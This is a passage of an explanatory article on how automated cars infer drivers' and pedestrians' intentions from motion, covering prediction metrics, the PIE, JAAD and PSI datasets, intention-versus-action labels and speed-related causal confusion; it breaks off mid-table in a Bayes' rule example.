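# Inferring the intentions and preferences of road users from their motion

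## What a road user's motion can and cannot show

Motion prediction means forecasting where drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. An automated car needs these forecasts to choose its own path, because the people around it don't tell it where they are going. In the car's software, prediction usually comes after perception, which turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, and before planning, which selects the car's actions. Researchers call the car that observes and predicts the "ego vehicle", and a road user's series of timed positions a "trajectory".

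The simplest way to predict a road user's motion is to assume that speed and direction stay constant, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second will be 30 metres further on in two seconds. This prediction is wrong when the driver brakes or turns for a reason that the car's last few positions don't show. Many methods therefore first estimate something about the person, such as the manoeuvre a driver is about to make or the gap a driver likes to keep, and use that estimate to predict the motion.

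### What a predictor receives and returns

Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, write the task as a single function, which in words is:

p(states over the next few seconds) = f(observations over the last few seconds)

Here f is the predictor, and p is a probability because people in the same position do not all do the same thing. The observations are mostly tracks, which record each nearby road user's position, speed and heading, often ten times a second. A map adds lanes, crossings and traffic rules. Some predictors also use camera images or laser scanner point clouds, which can show details missing from a track, such as a blinking indicator.

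A motion predictor usually returns a handful of trajectories. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, give each one a confidence between 0 and 1. They explain that one trajectory is too few because the same past and the same map are consistent with a driver either yielding or proceeding. Other predictors return a named manoeuvre, or a grid showing how likely each patch of road is to hold a vehicle.

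Researchers train and test these systems on recorded traffic. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that each dataset uses a reference moment to divide every scene into a history, which the predictor receives, and a future, which it must forecast. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the self-driving company Waymo, the history lasts one second and the future eight. In Argoverse 2, another large dataset from American cities, the history lasts five seconds and the future six.

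A recording shows only one of the ways a situation could have unfolded. If a driver yielded, the data doesn't show that the same driver might just as easily have gone ahead. The tracks in these benchmarks are also cleaner than what a car gets on the road, where measurements are noisy and a lorry can block the view.

### A car that slows in the next lane

Suppose the ego vehicle signals to merge into the next lane, and a car slightly behind it in that lane slows from 15 to 12 metres per second over two seconds. The driver may be yielding, preparing to turn into a side street, or reacting to something the ego vehicle's sensors cannot detect, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

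All three explanations fit the motion so far. They part company over the next four seconds, as some invented but plausible figures show:

| Why the driver slowed | What the car does next | Distance covered in four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding | Holds 12 m/s while a gap opens | 48 m |
| Preparing to turn | Brakes steadily to 4 m/s and leaves the road | 32 m |
| Reacting to something unseen, which stays in the way | Brakes hard to a stop | 18 m |
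| Reacting to something unseen, which then clears | Speeds up again to 15 m/s | 54 m |

The right response also depends on why the driver slowed. If the driver is yielding, they expect the ego vehicle to move over promptly. If the driver is about to turn, the ego vehicle can wait a moment and move into an empty lane. If the driver braked for a hazard, merging could take the ego vehicle into that hazard, or into the path of a car that is accelerating again.

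People, too, can misread intentions from motion. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how drivers negotiate largely through motion, for example by giving way to a car joining from a slip road. Someone used to such courtesies may see them where none is intended. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, showed thirty adults in a walk-in simulator part of a car's approach and asked whether the car was stopping for them or passing. When the car held a steady 25 km/h, nearly 90% judged at first that it was giving way if it started six seconds away, and 65% did if it started three seconds away. Participants corrected themselves only as they saw more of the approach.

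A turning driver has to slow for the bend anyway, so slowing may not signal yielding. Harkin calls this kinematic ambiguity in *Interaction at Intersections*. However, *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (2024) reports that pedestrians wearing a virtual-reality headset could identify the intentions of a decelerating vehicle from its motion, and crossed more often when it was yielding. How much motion reveals probably depends on how many other reasons a driver might have to slow, and there are more of these on a street with side turnings than at a crossing with no turnings nearby.

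One intention can also produce several motions. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) gives a yielding intent two forms, gradual deceleration and sudden braking. Sorting braking by its shape does not resolve the ambiguity. In *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context*, Laughter (2026) grouped 1,219 decelerations of cars following other cars in Argoverse 2 recordings, and found that about 63% were soft and early, while 31% came as the gap ahead closed quickly. The distance to a junction and the presence of pedestrians or cyclists made almost no difference to which group a deceleration fell into. If drivers brake in much the same way whether or not a junction is near, the shape of the braking is weak evidence that the junction is the reason.

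According to *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025), predicting which of two vehicles will go first is much easier one second before they interact than six seconds before, because by the last second the drivers' speeds and the gaps they leave usually show the order. But an ego vehicle that waits that long may miss its chance to merge.

### Intention, goal, preference, style and belief

*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) surveys 200 models of driver behaviour. It separates a driver's physical state, such as position and velocity, from an internal state that no sensor measures. Five concepts cover most of what researchers try to infer about that internal state.

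An *intention* is what a road user means to do soon, whether or not it happens. The slowing driver means to let the ego vehicle in, even if a horn from behind changes the plan. A *goal* is the place a road user is trying to reach within the time considered, like the side street 40 metres ahead that the slowing driver is heading for. A *preference* is how a person ranks outcomes. The slowing driver would rather arrive a little late than have another car squeeze in two metres in front. A *driving style* is a lasting pattern in how someone drives, such as the slowing driver's habit of braking early for everyone, on this trip and most others. A *belief* is what a person thinks is true about the road and the people on it. The slowing driver has noticed the indicator and thinks the ego vehicle is about to move over.

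A driver's motion can reflect several things at once, such as belief, preference, intention and style, and one of these can explain another. A driver who believes that a merge is coming and prefers a large gap will intend to yield. Style describes a habit, and a preference might be the reason for it. If the driver has braked for a child whom the ego vehicle cannot detect, the driver and the ego vehicle differ in belief, and the driver may have no intention towards the ego vehicle.

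Researchers model drivers' preferences, plans and beliefs mathematically. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (2021) represents preferences, such as a preferred speed and gap, in a formula that scores driving, similar to what other researchers call a reward function. In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), each of two merging drivers has a plan and uses the other vehicle's motion to form a probabilistic belief about where it will be. Attributing such beliefs to other people is called theory of mind.

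The literature is untidy about the word "intent". Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes*, found researchers using the terms for predicting trajectories, behaviour and intentions interchangeably, and recent work bears them out:

- In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) an intention is a manoeuvre, either keeping the lane or changing it.
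- *Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (2026) estimates the state that a vehicle is trying to reach, which is a goal in the sense above.
- The "intention points" of *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) are goals too, and their starting version comes from clustering the places where recorded trajectories ended.
- *INTENT* (2025) calls intention "a rather abstract concept" and works with classes of trajectory.
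- *BLInD* (2026), which deals with automatic emergency braking, rejects manoeuvres as too coarse and uses "intent" for a whole distribution over the future trajectories of the driver's own car.

The choice affects how useful a method with a good score is. A method that distinguishes only lane keeping from lane changing could label the slowing car "lane keeping" and be correct under all three explanations, but that label would not help an ego vehicle decide whether to merge.

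### Probabilities over hidden causes

A probability distribution over hidden causes lists possible explanations for a road user's motion and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. For the slowing car, the probabilities might be 0.5 for yielding, 0.3 for turning and 0.2 for reacting to something unseen. Such a list was the most common way to express uncertainty among the models of intention that Brown and colleagues reviewed. Some models instead keep only the most likely explanation and treat it as certain.

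A little arithmetic shows what that shortcut costs. Suppose the gap stays open for the next three seconds with probability 0.95 if the driver is yielding, 0.9 if the driver is turning, and 0.4 if the driver is reacting to something unseen. Weighting each figure by its explanation gives

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.825.

The gap closes about 17 times in 100. A planner that assumed yielding was certain would calculate only 5 times in 100, and so would greatly underestimate the risk of merging.

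The probabilities should be updated as evidence arrives, and the standard rule for this is Bayesian updating. For example, a flashing indicator on the slowing car would raise the probability that it will turn. Not every score between 0 and 1 is a probability, however. Zhou and colleagues need only a ranking of trajectories, so the confidences in their system need not add up to one, and a confidence of 0.8 need not mean "eight times in ten".

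### How researchers score a prediction

The usual measure of error in a trajectory forecast is displacement error, the distance between the predicted and true positions. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of this distance over all time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. A three-step forecast that is off by 1, 2 and 6 metres has an ADE of 3 metres and an FDE of 6 metres.

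When a predictor returns several trajectories, researchers often report the error of the best one, as minADE and minFDE. If two guesses end 6 metres and 0.5 metres from the road user's actual final position, the minFDE is 0.5 metres. On Waymo's benchmark, with six guesses, Zhou and colleagues reached a minADE of about 0.5 metres and a minFDE of about 1.1 metres. These measures are lenient, because the ego vehicle has to act before anyone can know which guess is best.

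When a method sorts motion into named classes such as "turning" and "not turning", accuracy, the share of correct answers, can mislead if one class is rare. If 5 of 100 slowing cars turn off, a method that always answers "not turning" is 95% accurate but never finds a turn. A method that flags 4 cars as turning and is right about 2 of them is also 95% accurate, with 2 false alarms and 3 missed turns.

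F1 tells the two methods apart. It combines precision, the share of flagged cars that really turn (2 of 4, or 0.5), with recall, the share of turning cars that the method flags (2 of 5, or 0.4):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44.

The method that never flags a turn gets an F1 of zero, but an F1 averaged over classes can still hide poor performance on a rare class. When Laughter trained a classifier to recognise the four braking groups from the first second of each event, the F1 weighted by group size was 0.86. For the rarest group, the F1 was 0.46, and the classifier found 7 of the 22 events.

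The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves. For a yes-or-no forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 that the slowing driver will yield scores 0.04 if the driver yields and 0.64 if not. If eight of ten such drivers yield, the average is 0.16. Forecasting 1 every time would average 0.20 and forecasting 0.5 would average 0.25, so the forecast that matches the actual frequency scores best. Trajectory benchmarks use a related score, Brier-minFDE, which Wang, Lavoie and colleagues define as the final error of the best trajectory plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the predictor gave that trajectory. If the best trajectory ends 1 metre off and had a probability of 0.3, the score is 1 + 0.49 = 1.49.

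### From a hidden cause to a movement

Displacement error measures only how close a predicted trajectory is to the real one, so a predictor can score well while being wrong about why the driver slowed. Inferring the reason requires assumptions about how reasons produce motion. Brown and colleagues define a driver model as a collection of assumptions, not all of them explicit, about what the driver observes, how that changes the driver's internal state, which action the driver then selects, and how the vehicle responds. Physics determines most of the vehicle's response, but the other assumptions are about the driver.

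What we can infer from the slowing car depends on how we assume drivers' intentions affect their braking. If we assume that yielding drivers brake gently and turning drivers brake firmly, a gentle loss of speed is evidence of yielding, but if we assume that both brake gently, the same two seconds of motion favour neither. A neural network trained on recorded traffic also relies on an assumption, namely that other drivers behave like the recorded ones. An evaluation of any inference method should therefore identify what the method assumes about how hidden causes produce motion and check whether road users behave that way.

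## Pedestrians: wanting to cross and actually crossing

A person standing at the kerb may want to cross, or may be waiting for a bus or a friend. Most researchers who study pedestrians ask only whether the person will cross, and many call the answer the person's "intention". But a person can want to cross without crossing, so a method that predicts one can be wrong about the other.

### Two hard cases

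Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, distinguish the intention to cross from the action of crossing in front of the ego vehicle, which a camera can record. They found that papers use the terms "intention prediction" and "action prediction" almost equally often, but nearly all of them predict actions.

Suppose a woman wants to reach a shop across the road. She sees a car coming, lets it pass and crosses behind it. She intended to cross the whole time, but under this definition she never performed the action, because she did not cross in front of the car. The correct output is therefore "yes" for a model that predicts intentions and "no" for one that predicts actions. The ego vehicle needs both predictions, because it probably doesn't have to stop but should allow for her losing patience and stepping out.

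Suppose a man walking along the pavement comes to a builder's skip and steps into the road for two seconds to get round it. He doesn't want to cross and he doesn't cross, so the right answer to both questions is "no", yet he is in the car's path. Rasouli and Kotseruba propose a third task that would cover his case, whatever his reason for being in the road. They divide the camera image into vertical strips, and the model must forecast which strip the person will occupy three seconds later, with the strips nearest the centre carrying the most risk. The task is difficult even for PedFormer, the best of the four models they tested, which found the right level of risk for 80% of samples in one dataset but averaged only 42% when each of the six levels counted equally.

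### Who decides what a pedestrian wanted

Researchers train and test crossing predictors mainly on two video datasets filmed from inside a moving car, JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) and PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation). A third, PSI (Pedestrian Situated Intent), focuses on how drivers judge pedestrians. For JAAD and PIE, annotators recorded whether each pedestrian crossed in front of the car, which anyone can check against the video. Intention is harder to label because someone has to judge it, and the judgments in the three datasets come from different people answering different questions.

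The JAAD annotators labeled bystanders as not intending to cross if they did not interact with the car or seemed irrelevant, and labeled everyone else as intending to cross. Rasouli and Kotseruba consider these labels too biased to use as evidence of intention, so in practice JAAD records whether pedestrians crossed rather than whether they intended to.

For the PIE dataset, viewers watched clips that ended at a set "critical point" and said whether the pedestrian wanted to cross the street, not necessarily in front of the car. Each pedestrian's score is the average of these answers, from 0 to 1, which also roughly shows how far the viewers agreed. Rasouli and Kotseruba divided this scale into thirds. Of 1,834 pedestrians, 1,285 fell in the top third, 329 in the bottom third, and 220, or 12%, in the middle, where the viewers were divided or undecided. There is more disagreement than the 12%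 suggests, since an average of 0.7 falls in the top third even if three viewers in ten said "no".

For PSI, 75 people aged 19 to 77 each spent about 15 hours judging video from the driver's point of view, according to NC State's *Human Cognition Models to Inspire AVs in Interaction Scenes*. They estimated whether the pedestrian intended to cross before the car reached the spot, with "not sure" as an option, and wrote down their reasons whenever their estimate changed. In one example, a pedestrian who appears to be a child is standing between two lanes. The estimate changes from "not sure" to "not cross", then to "cross" as the child moves back and forth and the traffic slows, and back to "not cross" when the child runs towards the far side of the road, away from the car.

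These differences are large enough to change the label for the woman who lets the car pass:

| Dataset | Who judges the intention | The question they answer | Intention label for the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD | The dataset's annotators | Does this person interact with the car? | Yes, if they think she reacted to the car |
| PIE | Viewers of short clips, with their answers averaged | Does this person want to cross the street? | Yes |
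| PSI | 75 viewers of driver's-view video | Does this person intend to cross before the car? | No |

PIE labels both whether viewers thought a pedestrian wanted to cross and whether the pedestrian actually crossed in front of the car. Percentages published by Rasouli and Kotseruba imply that in nearly two thirds of the test samples in which viewers thought the pedestrian wanted to cross, the pedestrian did not cross in front of the car. (Each sample is half a second of video, and one pedestrian can supply several, so people who wait a long time count more than once.) The test samples include almost no pedestrians who seemed not to want to cross and then did. PIE is therefore of very little use for testing how well a model handles pedestrians who cross when viewers don't expect them to, which is when a car most needs a warning.

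### From half a second of video to a yes or no

Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, describe a current classifier. It receives 16 frames of video, about half a second, and predicts whether a given pedestrian will start to cross between one and two seconds later. Its inputs are the images, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's bounding box in each frame, which is a rectangle given by the coordinates of two corners. Several of its parts are transformers, neural networks that weigh every element of a sequence against every other. The prediction takes five steps:

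1. A transformer reads the past boxes and speeds and forecasts both for the next two seconds. The classifier therefore predicts what the car will do as well as what the pedestrian will do.
2. A segmentation network labels each pixel in four of the frames as road, pavement, vehicle, person and so on. From these labels the system builds a small graph with the pedestrian at the centre, linked to the two largest other pedestrians, the two largest vehicles, the nearest pavement and two points on the road. Each link carries a distance and an angle, and a second transformer turns the graph into a list of numbers.
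3. A third transformer combines the past track, the forecast track and the numbers from the graph.
4. Separately, the system draws the observed and forecast boxes onto the four images, and an image network looks for visual clues such as the way the person is facing. A further transformer relates the four images to one another over time.
5. A few final layers merge the results of steps 3 and 4 into two scores, one for "crossing" and one for "not crossing".

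The whole process takes about 0.2 seconds on a consumer graphics card, not counting the time needed to detect and track the pedestrian. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres in 0.2 seconds.

TrajFusionNet+ has no separate input for pose (the positions of the head, limbs and joints), although some of that information is visible in the images. Other classifiers do have one. PCPA, a 2020 model that researchers still use for comparison, runs a pose detector on each frame and learns how much weight to give pose, position, speed and appearance.

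The subtitle of Landry and Akhloufi's paper speaks of "pedestrian crossing intention", but the labels that train the final layers record whether the person crossed. By Rasouli and Kotseruba's definitions, the classifier predicts actions. The same is true of the models that Landry and Akhloufi compare it with, some of which appear here:

| Model | Year | PIE accuracy | PIE F1 | JAAD accuracy | JAAD F1 |
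|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PedFormer | 2023 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| LSOP-Net | 2025 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GTransPDM | 2025 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| TrajFusionNet | 2026 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| TrajFusionNet+ | 2026 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

On PIE, the best 2026 model only matches the best 2023 model. Takken and You (2026) report in *NightSteps* that PCIP, another 2026 model, has the same accuracy as TrajFusionNet+ on both datasets. On JAAD, F1 is more informative than accuracy because only 490 of the 2,580 pedestrians in the full dataset cross. A model that always predicted "not crossing" would be right for 81% of them, and PedFormer has an accuracy of 0.93 even though it finds fewer than half of the crossings.

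### One model, both questions

Rasouli and Kotseruba tested whether intention and action are different problems for a machine by training four models on each task using PIE, and the models ranked differently on the two tasks. PedFormer, which relies mostly on the movement of the pedestrian and the car, was best at predicting actions. The results on intention were mixed, but models that process images and posture in detail did better on several measures. This makes sense if people who want to cross show it in where they look before they show it in how they move.

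None of the four models was good at estimating intention. Their accuracy ranged from 70% to 76%, and always answering "yes" would have scored 75%, because viewers thought the pedestrian wanted to cross in 75% of the test samples. For actions, the models reached 83% to 89%, compared with 72% for always answering "no".

Rasouli and Kotseruba then trained PedFormer on both tasks at once and counted how often each answer was right:

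| | Action right | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Intention right** | 63.0% | 10.9% |
| **Intention wrong** | 22.6% | 3.5% |

These four figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the samples. The text of the paper wrongly describes the 10.9% as a share of the "partially agreeing samples", the ones with exactly one right answer. That group makes up about a third of those samples. The paper also breaks each of the four groups down by what the pedestrian wanted and did, and those figures are shares within a group. For example, in 70% of the samples where only the intention was right, the pedestrian wanted to cross and did. So in between 7% and 8% of all samples, the model recognised that the pedestrian wanted to cross but missed the crossing.

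This is the most dangerous kind of mistake in the table, and it accounts for about four fifths of the crossings the model missed. An ego vehicle could detect these pedestrians by treating every recognised wish to cross as a warning. But many people who want to cross end up waiting, so the vehicle would also get at least five needless warnings for each missed crossing it recovered. Rasouli and Kotseruba conclude that the two predictions can complement each other. That seems right, but an estimate of intention is better suited to deciding whom to watch than when to brake.

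In about half of the samples where PedFormer got only the action right, the viewers were unsure of the pedestrian's intention, and almost none of those pedestrians crossed. PedFormer almost never predicts "unsure", so it was right about the intention in roughly 1 in 100 samples with that label. Most of these pedestrians were standing still, which gave a model built around movement little information.

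The predictions for a single pedestrian can also change from moment to moment. When Rasouli and Kotseruba counted a pedestrian as a failure if the model's prediction changed at any point in the track, the separately trained PedFormer's accuracy on actions fell from 91% to 80%. A car that acted on each new prediction might brake, release and brake again within two seconds.

### Reading the driver through the car's speed

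The people who filmed PIE and JAAD drove normally, which meant slowing down for pedestrians, so the car's speed is a clue to whether a pedestrian will cross. The car was stationary in 1,002 of Rasouli and Kotseruba's PIE test samples, and the pedestrian went on to cross in 792 of them. When the car was moving at 30 km/h or more, the pedestrian crossed in 25 of 692 samples.

Whether the car is standing still is a strong clue to whether the pedestrian will cross. On these 4,458 samples, a rule that ignores the pedestrian and predicts a crossing whenever the car is standing still would have an accuracy of 85%, a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.70. SFGRU, a neural network that receives the pedestrian's image, posture and movement as well as the car's speed, had an accuracy of 83% and an F1 of 0.65 on the same samples.

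Slow cars and crossing pedestrians go together for at least three reasons. The driver may have seen the pedestrian and braked. Both may be obeying a traffic light, and the car faced a red light in about two thirds of the crossing samples. Or the pedestrian may have decided to cross because the car slowed, as people often did in the virtual-reality study of yielding vehicles. A model that has learned only that low speed predicts crossing cannot distinguish these explanations, which have different consequences once a car has no human driver.

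The red light remains a good clue for an automated car, and a pedestrian who responds to slowing will respond to an automated car's slowing too. But the model can no longer use a human driver's reaction as evidence, as it could in the recordings, where the driver spotted the pedestrian and braked. In an automated car, the planner sets the speed, and it may not brake until the predictor forecasts a crossing. If the car is moving fast, the model predicts no crossing, so the car keeps moving fast. Mistaking an effect for a cause in this way is called causal confusion, and *Causal Confusion in Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2025) applies the term to this task.

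Performance at different speeds fits this worry, although the published figures overstate it. Rasouli and Kotseruba use average precision, which is high when the people who cross come at the top of a list ordered by predicted probability. PedFormer's score falls from 0.95 when the car is stationary to 0.16 at 30 km/h or more. But a random ordering scores roughly the share of people who cross, which is 0.79 in the first group and 0.04 in the second. The model therefore still detects something about pedestrians at higher speeds, but too little to be much use, because most of the people it ranks as likely to cross will not. The higher-speed result is also uncertain because it is based on only 25 samples.

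Two further experiments measure how much the models gain from knowing the car's speed. When Landry and Akhloufi withheld it from TrajFusionNet+, the F1 on PIE dropped from 0.87 to 0.81. Nearly all the loss was in recall, which fell from 0.88 to 0.76, so the speed had helped the model find people who were about to cross. On JAAD, which records speed only in rough categories such as "decelerating", the F1 dropped from 0.73 to 0.71.

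The other experiment used vision-language models, which accept both images and text. In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4V 16 frames and a written question. The model was 62% accurate when the prompt drew attention to posture and body orientation. Adding the car's current speed raised accuracy to 64%, and adding a sentence about how that speed had just changed raised it to 72%. Information about braking thus helped far more than the current speed. The model may have been inferring the pedestrian's intention from the driver's reaction, but pedestrians who wait for cars to slow would produce the same pattern.

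### New streets, new datasets

If a model has learned the habits of one set of drivers and the look of one city, it should do worse elsewhere. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, were early to test this. They trained eleven models on PIE and tested them on JAAD, then did the reverse. They left out the car's speed because JAAD has no measurements of it. Every model did worse on the dataset it hadn't been trained on, and some did worse than random guesses that matched the share of people who cross. General-purpose video networks did about as well as models designed for pedestrians. A ranking of models on a single dataset is therefore a poor guide to which would do best on a new street.

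Landry and Akhloufi tried a gentler test. They trained TrajFusionNet+ on PIE and JAAD together, without the car's speed, and tested it on each. Setting this beside their other results separates the cost of losing the speed from the cost of having to cope with both datasets:

| How TrajFusionNet+ was trained | F1 on PIE | F1 on JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| On one dataset, with speed | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| On one dataset, without speed | 0.81 | 0.71 |
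| On both datasets, without speed | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The extra training data made the model's predictions worse, when more data would normally improve them. This suggests that the model had been fitting peculiarities of each dataset. The performance of older models fell further. Under these conditions, PCPA's F1 on JAAD was 0.50, and a 2022 model by Yang and colleagues had a recall of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.20, meaning that it predicted a crossing for practically everyone. These models had trained on examples from both datasets, so a test in an unfamiliar city would produce even worse results.

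Crossing is even harder to predict in Indian traffic. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 5,000 pedestrians filmed by day and night on crowded streets, often with no signals or marked crossings. It reports AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who crosses than to a random person who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. PCPA's AUC was 0.86 on PIE and 0.71 on IDD-PeD, and its F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.33. On IDD-PeD, PCPA's AUC fell from 0.74 by day to 0.65 at night, and that of another model, I3D, fell from 0.65 to 0.51.

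IDD-PeD has its own training examples, so these figures show that its streets are difficult to predict. They do not measure how well a model trained in Toronto, where PIE was filmed, would transfer to India. Bokkasam and colleagues point to "rolling behaviour", in which pedestrians pause, hesitate or change direction even after starting to cross. Drivers on these streets also yield less, and the recording cars were moving at a median of 30 km/h, whereas many frames in PIE come from a stationary car. This probably weakens the speed clue, which may explain part of the drop.

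### General-purpose models and night scenes

Vision-language models might avoid the problem of narrow training data because they learn from a wide range of images and text. Azarmi and colleagues write that these models "consistently outperform" conventional ones, but their own results are less favourable. On PIE, GPT-4V had an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.91 for PIP-Net, a model built for the task. On FU-PIP, a smaller dataset of busy junctions, the two were nearly level, with 0.74 and 0.73. On JAAD, GPT-4V had the highest accuracy, although some conventional models had a higher F1. These results show that, with a good prompt, a model without special training can perform nearly as well as a specialised one on unfamiliar scenes. Azarmi and colleagues found their prompt through 40 rounds of automatic rewording, using 365 labelled examples.

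Takken and You tested newer models at night, which PIE leaves out entirely and which JAAD covers in only three clips. They cut 115 two-second clips from dashcam video of six cities, and asked ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five people with driving licences whether the marked pedestrian would cross:

| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, on average | 88% | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 0.64 |
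| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 0.43 |

Only 32 of the clips show a crossing, so always answering "no" would be right 72% of the time, which is better than Gemini and not far behind ChatGPT. The task was easier than usual in one respect, because each clip ran up to the moment the person did or didn't step out, while models tested on PIE have to predict at least a second ahead. Takken and You did not run the same models on daytime clips or test any purpose-built crossing predictor, and one person assigned all the labels. The results are good evidence that people still beat these two models at night, but they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from darkness.

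The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. In Buenos Aires, a pedestrian came out quickly from behind a large object and stopped at the last moment. All five people predicted that the pedestrian would cross, while both models correctly predicted that they would not. In Madrid, all five people and both models predicted that a pedestrian standing still at the kerb would stay there, but the pedestrian crossed after a traffic light outside the picture turned green.

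### What might help

Leaving out the car's speed only partly solves the speed problem, because a network can recover much of the car's motion from the pedestrians' bounding boxes alone. As a car approaches someone standing on the pavement, that person's box grows and drifts towards the edge of the picture, and when the car stops, the box stops changing. Withholding speed also discards useful information, because pedestrians respond to it. A better test would report results separately for moving cars, but PIE has so few crossings at higher speeds that someone would first have to collect more.

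Broader training helps somewhat. Gesnouin and colleagues compared two copies of I3D, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on a large collection of sports videos. When both were trained and tested on PIE, the pretrained copy had an AUC of 0.72 and the other had 0.55. To imitate more varied conditions, they also averaged the predictions of three networks, each trained on a different dataset. The AUCs on PIE were then 0.64 with pretraining and 0.59 without, so most of the advantage was gone.

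Another approach is to accept that the model will make mistakes and try to make it less confident when it does. This requires probabilities that match actual frequencies. Temperature scaling, a common correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, cut the average mismatch on PIE from 0.026 to 0.020 in Gesnouin and colleagues' ordinary test. When they averaged networks from different datasets, it raised the mismatch slightly, from 0.053 to 0.058. A method that treats the network's final layer as uncertain did better, at 0.045. A correction tuned on familiar streets may therefore be misleading on unfamiliar ones.

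A model can also withhold predictions for unusual cases. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, measure how far each new case lies from the training examples and set aside the most distant. On the first version of PSI, setting aside a fifth of the cases raised accuracy on the rest from 89% to 94%. On the second, larger version, it rose from 71% to 75%. The car still has to respond to the pedestrians in the cases set aside, presumably by slowing down, so the benefit depends on how often slowing down is acceptable.

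### Whose state of mind the label records

Ashayer and colleagues predict labels of intention. Their F1 is 0.90 on the first version of PSI, compared with 0.80 for ClipCross, a recent vision-language method. On the second version, their F1 is 0.78. But some of their inputs come from explanations that PSI's viewers wrote while judging the videos. A viewer who writes that a pedestrian "may be looking for an opportunity to cross" has nearly stated the label. When Ashayer and colleagues removed the group of inputs that includes a numerical summary of this text and facts about the traffic, the F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.75. A car on the road would not have these written explanations, so the F1 of 0.90 probably overstates how well the method would work there.

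The same difficulty affects every model that learns intention from PIE or PSI, even one that takes only video as input. The labels record what onlookers thought, with no account from the pedestrian, so using them as labels of intention assumes that the onlookers judged the pedestrian's state of mind correctly. A PIE score of 0.5 could mean that the pedestrian was undecided or had a firm plan that viewers couldn't see, and a model trained to reproduce that score can't distinguish the two.

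Researchers disagree about how stable this state of mind is. Rasouli and Kotseruba hold that someone who wants to reach a shop keeps wanting to cross whatever the traffic does. They point out that their models' scores on intention change little with the car's speed. This is weak evidence, because models that do no better than always answering "yes" would score fairly steadily whatever pedestrians wanted. In NC State's account, the relevant intention is to cross before a particular car, and it can change from moment to moment. The first kind of intention is closer to a goal, and the second is closer to a short-term plan. A pedestrian can have both at once, so a single label is not enough to record them.

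Onlookers' judgements are still worth having. The five people who watched the night clips were right about the outcome 88% of the time, and a car that could judge pedestrians as well as an attentive driver would be useful. But onlookers can all make the same mistake, as they did about the pedestrian in Buenos Aires. If researchers train a model on onlookers' labels and test it against more of their labels, the test will count that mistake as correct when the model repeats it.

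## Goals and manoeuvres: where a vehicle is heading

A driver who wants to turn left may first change lanes and stop for oncoming traffic. *LOKI* (Girase, Gang and colleagues, 2021) separates the driver's long-term goal from their short-term intent. The goal is the position the driver wants to reach by the end of the forecast, here a point on the road to the left. The intent is how the driver gets there, so it can change from "lane change" to "stopped" to "turn left" while the goal stays the same.

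LOKI is a dataset of 644 scenes from central Tokyo, in which annotators labelled each road user's action five times a second. Girase and colleagues defined a road user's current intent as its action 0.8 seconds later, so a moving car that has stopped by then counts as intending to stop. Like most crossing labels for pedestrians, this label records what the road user did next.

If the ego vehicle knew the slowing driver's goal, it would know whether the car is about to turn. It could not tell from the goal alone whether the driver is yielding or braking for a hazard, because the driver is going straight on in both cases. The ego vehicle therefore has to compare possible reasons for the slowing as well as possible destinations.

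### Bayes' rule and the slowing car

Bayes' rule gives each explanation a probability after a new observation. It needs two numbers for each one. The prior is the probability of the explanation before the observation, and the likelihood is the chance of seeing that observation if the explanation is true:

p(explanation | observation) = p(observation | explanation) × p(explanation) / p(observation)

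To find p(observation), multiply prior by likelihood for every explanation and add up the products. Dividing by this total makes the new probabilities, called posteriors, add up to one. Suppose the ego vehicle observes the slowing car brake gently, with these invented figures:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of gentle braking | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
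| Preparing to turn | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
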